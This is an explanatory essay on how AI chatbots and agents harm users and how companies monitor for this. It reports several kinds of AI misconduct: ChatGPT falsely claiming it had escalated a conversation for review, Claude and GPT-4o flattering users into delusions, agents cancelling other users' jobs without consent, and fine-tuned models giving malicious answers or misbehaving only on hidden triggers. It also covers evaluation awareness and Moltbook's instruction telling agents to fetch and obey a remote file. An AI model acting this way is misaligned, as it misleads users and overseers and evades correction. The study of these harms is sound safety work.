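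Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied this kind of loss in a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Boles reports that they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums for users of Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's update, in February 2023, removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. It also affected adults in other countries, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. The ChatGPT update was the launch of GPT-5.

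| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both apps wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The study is stronger than a survey of heavy users in one respect, because the timing of the changes depended on the companies and not on the users' state of mind. But people who post on these forums are not typical users, and people annoyed by other features of GPT-5 would also have added to the negative posts. The researchers classified words such as "depressed" and "can't cope" and did not assess anyone's health. De Freitas thinks the reactions reflect both the people and the design of the apps.

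He also argues that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself, since it can give people security and support. The danger is that a company can take the AI away. Users' attachment made a harmful design hard for OpenAI to withdraw, much as Collingridge would have predicted. The model's warmth encouraged some people's delusions but comforted others, many of whom relied on it by August 2025. A company can reduce the shock by giving notice and changing a model's manner gradually, but a gradual change exposes people at risk of delusions to the old behaviour for longer.

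### What OpenAI could have foreseen

After leaving OpenAI, Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The record supports her on the general danger. She had tested the model on vulnerable users' questions in 2020, a researcher described in 2021 how an AI system might pursue human approval above all else, and OpenAI's own guidelines already required its models to avoid sycophancy before the April update. When the company wrote that personal advice "wasn't a primary focus", it was describing its priorities, and it could have known about the risk while giving it low priority.

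OpenAI's defense is stronger on the particulars. Krueger's warning concerned a companion app that ran on an older model, and OpenAI did stop working with that app. Nobody seems to have predicted how many people would confide in a general assistant, or that several harmless-looking changes would combine as they did in HH. Employees at a large company also warn about many things that never happen, and those warnings don't appear in later investigations.

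OpenAI could have taken precautions without predicting the harm exactly. A test for sycophancy was feasible in 2022 and would have cost very little compared with training a model. Searching conversations for signs of distress was harder and raised privacy questions, but the company was already looking for fraud and foreign influence operations. The failure in April 2025 is therefore best described as a known kind of harm that OpenAI had not set up a way to measure.

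After the emails of March 2025 and the rollback in April, OpenAI could no longer call the harm unexpected. It responded with GPT-5, alerts for parents and reminders to take breaks, but the pressure to keep people talking remained. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model was not connecting with users. The memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

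## Searching for harm in millions of conversations

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the OpenAI team that searched conversations for harm in early 2025 was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress.

To detect a known harm, a company needs examples or a description of it. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists hash-matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models among the company's tools. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files investigators have already identified, so it can't find a new image. A classifier can recognize a new image, but only of a kind its makers trained it to recognize. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company combines blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation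 with a classifier from Thorn, a child protection organization, to detect child abuse material.

Even working perfectly, none of these tools would pick out a chat in which ChatGPT tells a man that his formula will change the world. The chat contains no threat, illegal image or stolen card number, and the user may be delighted with it. Before OpenAI could search for delusions, someone had to notice them and describe what to look for.

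### Counting signs of distress

OpenAI published its initial estimates of distress among its users in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Its staff first wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress and to good and bad replies, which outside clinicians reviewed. The company then applied the guides to a sample of real conversations and estimated how common each kind of distress was among all users.

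| Sign in the conversation | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of messages about suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. Some people belong in more than one row.

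The estimates describe what users wrote, so they can't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share showing signs of psychosis or mania could range from 0.07 percent, if the same people showed them every week, to about 3.6 percent, if different people did each week. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of the population is prone to delusional thinking. These people might be vulnerable to a flattering chatbot, but most would show no signs in a given week.

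OpenAI also estimated that an October update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these conversations by 65 to 80 percent compared with the August version. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found 39 to 52 percent fewer unsatisfactory ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. However, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, so the standard for checking the system, like toxicity labels, was partly a matter of opinion.

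### Why most alarms are false

Rare problems are hard to find even with an accurate detector. Suppose a company checks a million users, of whom 0.07 percent, or 700, show signs of psychosis or mania. Its detector flags 90 percent of those 700 people (its sensitivity) and leaves 99 percent of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
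| Users without signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flags, or about 6 percent, are correct. The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but it checks 999,300 people who could trigger a false alarm and only 700 who are real cases. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 800 million users, this detector would raise about 8 million false alarms a week. If each reviewer could check 500 flagged users a week, the company would need about 17,000 reviewers.

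The same errors make it hard to count cases. The detector flags 1.06 percent of users, 15 times the true share. If the company knows its error rates, it can correct the figure:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, this gives the correct answer of 0.07 percent. But the company would get 0.13 percent if it wrongly believed the rate was 0.95 percent, and 0.01 percent if it believed the rate was 1.05 percent. An error of one false alarm per 2,000 users could therefore nearly double the estimate or remove most of it. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures significantly, but it did not publish its detector's error rates alongside them.

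A second check can remove many false alarms. If it keeps 90 percent of the real cases and rejects 95 percent of the false alarms, 567 real cases and about 500 false alarms remain, so slightly more than half of the remaining flags are correct. But the two checks may make the same mistakes. For example, both could wrongly flag a novelist who is writing the thoughts of a paranoid narrator.

How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what it does with a flag. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model, which does very little harm to a wrongly flagged user, while a visit from the police can harm that user seriously.

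### Grouping conversations without a list of harms

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, built to find uses and problems that nobody had thought to look for. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups conversations with similar embeddings into clusters. A language model then writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings. An analyst browses the headings for anything unexpected.

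In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to run Clio often.

Clio can reveal harm that is invisible in any one conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the cluster, found a coordinated spam operation and removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio after its October 2024 launch of a model that could operate a computer, because staff knew they could not predict every way people might misuse the model.

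Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a language model rate how concerning the conversations in each cluster were, then looked for clusters where these ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers often flagged harmless conversations, such as requests for help with a résumé or discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But they flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster of unrestrained role play on sensitive themes.

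Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. What it finds also depends on the question the language model answers about each conversation. If the question is about the user's task, a chat about a world-changing formula will probably be grouped with mathematics homework. A question about how Claude responds to users' beliefs might separate the two, but an analyst probably wouldn't ask it unless they already suspected a problem.

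OpenAI has tried using changes in users' mood as a more general warning sign. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models search past conversations for users who became more upset, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's guidelines for its models. One user lost data because ChatGPT misunderstood an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted entire rows. Another waited hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. The reasoning models then grouped the failures and, without a list of what to look for, identified known differences between versions, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone. But this method is poorly suited to finding sycophancy, since flattery usually improves a person's mood.

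### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) combined classifiers with Clio's clustering to look for a subtler harm. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

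The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. When it gave a rating of moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. The researchers then clustered descriptions of the behaviour.

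| Risk | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases | Signs that harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or provides made-up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

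About one conversation in 300 also contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. This rate of 0.076 percent is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07 percent, because Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's behaviour posed a risk, while OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness.

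The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Software development made up about 40 percent of all use, so an average over all conversations understates the risk for someone who mostly asks for personal advice.

Claude usually distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user, and seldom by inventing facts. In one cluster, people described surveillance by relatives or intelligence agencies, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users then made larger claims. Some people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of such beliefs. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me".

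These rates are uncertain for the same reason as OpenAI's. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that doesn't show how often it wrongly rated an ordinary conversation as severe. If it did so once in 2,000 conversations, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. The first screening also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues present the results as a broad picture and warn against treating the rates as precise.

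The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because people discussed risky subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The new versions of Claude released at about that time may have contributed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers can't separate these explanations with the data they have.

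User ratings were a poor warning of harm. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favorably than average, and did the same for conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. They gave lower ratings than average when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. People who believe a delusion have no reason to complain about it. OpenAI had trained its April 2025 update partly on ratings like these.

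### A million words with ChatGPT

A study of separate conversations can't follow one person over weeks, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, did so in one case. Allan Brooks, the recruiter whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had found a way to break the internet, gave Adler the full transcripts of more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports running OpenAI's published safety classifiers on the transcripts. The classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

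OpenAI therefore had tools that could detect behaviour like this. It is unclear whether the company was using them on live conversations at the time, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Flags in one known case also don't show how often the classifiers would flag ordinary users.

But repeated flags are much stronger evidence than a single one. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of messages, someone who sends 100 messages would get about one false flag, and if the errors were independent, the chance of ten or more would be less than one in ten million. In practice errors cluster, so the novelist could still get dozens of false flags. Even so, a company that counted each person's flags over several weeks would have far fewer false alarms than one that reacted to single messages. Adler recommends using such tools to look for users at risk.

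Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. When he asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI, it said it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". This was false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no way to request a review. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering his transcripts. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. After he objected, it sent general advice about thinking critically and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down.

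Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and that many of its support staff are not equipped to help people in crisis. But a complaint like this one can reveal a harm that no classifier has been built to detect yet. A company loses this way of finding new harms if its support staff can only choose from standard replies to familiar problems.

### The people who read the chats

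OpenAI pays people to read users' conversations, but mostly for reasons other than finding harm. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that it is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies in real chats to help improve them. The contractors' job is not to find users in danger, though part of their work is to make the model less sycophantic, which may prevent some harm. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

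Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of messages for dangerous conversations and cannot keep up. Such a backlog is likely even if the detection software works well, because a low error rate still produces many false alarms across millions of messages. A warning read a week late may still help improve the next model, but it is of little use to someone who was in crisis when they wrote the message.

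OpenAI treats danger to the user and danger to others differently. When someone seems to be planning to hurt other people, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. The company may call the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat. The Mainstream (2025) explains that OpenAI did not report suicidal users to the police that year, to protect their privacy. ChatGPT directed them to a helpline instead.

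Before a shooting in Canada, OpenAI's software flagged conversations in which the later suspect, Jesse Van Rootselaar, described gun violence. Staff debated whether to report them to the police and decided against it, according to AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats*. The detection worked, but the staff's judgment about what the flag meant failed to prevent the attack.

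Judging when to call the police is harder than it looks after a shooting. If one user in 10 million is planning a killing, that is 90 people among 900 million users. A detector that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users would flag 81 people planning a killing and about 900,000 who are not. Reviewers can dismiss most of the innocent cases quickly, but many of those left will be people writing fiction or expressing anger they will never act on. A lower threshold for calling the police would prevent some attacks, but it would also send officers to many people who had done nothing.

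In April 2026 OpenAI said that when it detects someone who may be planning violence, its responses include revoking access to its services (OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*). Closing an account stops ChatGPT from helping with a plan, but it also stops the company from seeing what the person does next, and it does not warn anyone who might be in danger.

### Privacy and outside access

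Better detection usually requires a company to know more about each user. In its ordinary use, Clio protects privacy by discarding clusters with too few people or conversations. A model also removes any cluster whose summary contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters from a test on 5,000 conversations, but they could not offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy because Clio produces free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

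When Anthropic searches for violations of its rules, it removes some of these protections. It keeps small clusters in the results and lets a few authorized staff trace results to individual accounts. Otherwise the company could learn that somebody was in danger or breaking the rules but be unable to act.

Following a person over time is even more intrusive. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT information about risks that become clear only across several conversations. In the company's tests with one model, the summaries improved safe responses by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note about someone's mental state could affect how ChatGPT responds to them in later conversations. People who know a company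 keeps such notes may also stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who have confided in nobody else.

Outside researchers can check very little of this, because companies decide who sees the conversations. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through shareable links, according to Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data*. It found that people overwhelmingly wanted advice and companionship, not help with work. Anthropic's much larger samples contained mostly practical tasks such as programming. The products attract different users, and people also choose which chats to share. Few would publish a link to a conversation about suicide. An outsider with only public chats can't tell how much of the difference comes from each cause.

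Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from publishing data about how people use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for releasing figures that could embarrass them. But each company chose the definitions and the sample for its own study, and nobody outside the companies could repeat the count. Anthropic did publish its instructions to the rating model, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own chatbot.

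### Harm outside the conversation

Some harm never appears in a chat transcript. A user who follows bad advice and loses a friend may never return to mention it, so Sharma and colleagues consider their counts of actual harm a probable minimum. The transcript would also lack the friend's side of the story. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) adds harms that build up over months, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot or a young professional's failure to develop their own judgment. Each message may be harmless, so testing single replies would not reveal the problem.

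Williams and Scurrell propose that independent bodies monitor AI systems after release, much as drug regulators track side effects that appear only after approval. A survey they cite found that fewer than half of organizations that use AI actively monitor it for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9 percent of small firms do. To detect harms that develop slowly, a monitor would also need information from outside the chats, which it could gather by, for example, asking the same people about their friendships and work every few months.

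More testing before release cannot fully replace studying real conversations, partly because AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the behaviours that have become a major challenge for safety testing. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass every check and then flatter a vulnerable user. Conversations with real users are better evidence of how a model normally behaves, but they become available only after people have been exposed to the risk. The *Consensus* therefore recommends studying effects on mental health through real-world trials with a gradual release, as in clinical trials, so that a company can find a problem while few people are using the new model.

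## Language models fine-tuned and put to work in teams

A gradual release shows a company how its model behaves with real users. But many customers use systems the company never released, such as a version they have fine-tuned on their own data or a group of models that assign work to one another.

A hospital can test a sepsis alarm against its intended purpose, but a general-purpose language model has no single purpose, since customers use the same model to write software, answer patients' questions and book flights. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such a model's capabilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the software around it, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse it. Developers mostly test one model in conversation with one user. Testing 50 kinds of task, with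 ten sets of tools and in teams of one, four or nine models, would require checking 1,500 combinations before any customer had changed the model.

### Training on flawed code

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code. In each example, a user asked for something ordinary, such as a function that copies a file, and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write flawed code, as expected, but also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model said it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it, and it advised someone fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

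The fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on one set of questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) explain in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's group picked the eight questions in the first set after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour, but fixed the larger set in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how often the model gave misaligned answers.

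Two control conditions helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did a model trained on the original insecure answers when the user had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so bad code alone could not explain the result. Betley's group suggested that the apparent intention mattered, because giving hidden flaws to an unsuspecting user implies malice, unlike providing flaws on request.

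A customer could cause the problem by accident, for example by fine-tuning a model on years of the company's careless code. The evidence on such ordinary data is mixed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found broad misalignment after training on real answers from a chemistry forum, and more of it after training on answers that readers had voted down. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found it with human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

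### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a cause inside GPT-4o, using a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million recurring patterns, called features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad answers, then strengthened each one in the original model. Ten had a strong effect, and the most powerful was one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

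On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad answers makes it more likely to write like a malicious one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to such persona features in four other models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

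In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil character. Before any fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal representation of each test question with its average representation of the training questions. After fine-tuning, the closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Models simply instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

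These results show that the effect is uneven, but they don't rule out a role for persona features, which could be more active on some questions than on others. In three of the four datasets, the questions closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, so they may have left more room for a harmful answer.

Models also differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight smaller models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. If *r* is the share of bad answers, their score for each kind is:

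change = (*r* after − *r* before) ÷ (1 − *r* before)

A model whose share of bad answers rises from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to size. The lowest-scoring model has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged, which may partly explain its score.

Domingues and colleagues also tested the same fine-tuned models with the eight original questions, the best-known test of misalignment. For the models trained on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers was zero, but a separate test for discrimination showed an increase of 0.18. A customer who used only the eight questions would have found no problem.

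### Repairs that hide the problem

Emergent misalignment may be harder to reverse than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues eliminated it in their tests by training the affected model on 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, initially saw an even faster recovery in a smaller model, after 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further training on bad advice could make the repaired model misaligned again.

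In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the examples, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But the rate rose to 25 percent when the system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the training data.

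The trigger can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user bored on a road trip, but gave one 8.7 percent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. The group also revisited the control in which users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. After this training, a newer model, GPT-4.1, still looked safe on the usual questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. Including a legitimate reason in the training examples therefore protects a model less reliably than the first experiments suggested.

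*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five safeguards that companies could apply during training when they let customers fine-tune their models. The best was to mix general examples into the customer's data, chosen by how much the ratings from aligned and misaligned models differed. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this way of choosing examples, but their results suggest that a company should also check the resulting model with prompts that resemble the customer's data.

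Another option is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as it learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had at least 90 percent of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment grew as a model fitted its training data more closely, and that changing the learning schedule did not prevent this. The two results are compatible if a model learns most of the task early and then goes on fitting finer details of the data. But stopping early can hide misalignment. When given prompts designed to provoke it, one of Schreiber and Goldstein's early copies behaved much like the fully trained version.

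### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a calendar, to work through a task in steps with little or no supervision. Customers increasingly split large jobs among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team acts as safely as a single agent running on the same model.

One of the agents' tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

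No program can catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost within $1,000. Catching 95 percent means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that stays within $1,000 can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

In the basic team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program, which means it missed about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against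 misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A customer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how its model behaves alone, or even from how the same team does on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Coders often tested only their own part, so the team was less likely to discover that the finished program was missing patients. When an agent did notice, it was also less likely to fix the problem. This isn't necessarily bad behaviour in a single coder, since developers train agents to stay within their assigned task and an agent that rewrites others' work can do damage. But if every agent stays within its own part, none is responsible for dealing with the missing patients.

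To test the explanation, the researchers compared the gains from different arrangements before and after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, whether any noticed the harm, and whether any tried to fix it.

| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Gain over the basic team, in points | Gain left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
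| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The three behaviours explain most of the safety lead's benefit, as the theory predicts, but almost none of the benefit of the document in which the manager set out safety requirements before dividing the work. The document seems instead to have made each coder more cautious. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

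The explanation has some weaknesses. The researchers used a language model to judge the agents' behaviour from their transcripts and gave it each program's results beforehand, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to quote evidence for them. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The safety score in the sepsis task also counts only missed cases, so a program that treated everyone would get a perfect score.

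The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted help with tasks such as evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models. All the models tested were Anthropic's, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

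### One agent for each user

Agents in a company's team have the same goal, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people who have to share something. They compared a team with one agent per user against a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of their four settings, when the agents could message each other.

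| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a budget for AI jobs | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share testing machines before a release | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic calendar | Patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

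In the first setting, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of 16. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a high total score can hide bad treatment of some members.

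In the fourth setting, agents arranged a shared food order or a trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it had not read the message when it paid. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as a request to eat early because of a medication schedule.

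The remedies differed by setting. In the shared budget, a lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped considerably. In the group orders, letting only a lead agent pay made almost no difference, but requiring the agent to read its messages before paying fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's earlier failures, compared with 46 percent when the failed cases were rerun without changes. In the clinic, firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from relatives raised the team's success rate to 95.3 percent.

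A coordinator has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. It needs information about every user's affairs, and people with competing interests may not trust the same agent. When strangers' agents interact on the internet, there may be no one with the authority to appoint a coordinator or write rules for everyone.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In early 2026 many people connected their personal agents to a public network. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer, connects to messaging apps and carries out tasks. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), the owner describes the agent's character and duties in text files and can choose among models from several companies.

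On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where AI agents could post and humans could only watch. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), Moltbook was separate from the OpenClaw project, and Schlicht said his own agent had built it without any human-written code. Agents meant to run errands for their owners were now also reading and answering posts by strangers' agents. Tests of a model in a private conversation would not cover this use.

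To join Moltbook, an agent's owner installed a set of instructions from the site. *Form Without Function* (2026) says they told the agent to download a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. Anyone who controlled that file could change what a large number of agents did on private computers. On 2 February, Reuters reported that the security firm Wiz had found a big security hole in Moltbook (cited in *Let There Be Claws*, 2026). The hole endangered users, but its discovery does not show that an attacker used it to harm anyone. Posts could also be dangerous, and *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) developed a score for the risk that a post would induce other agents to act.

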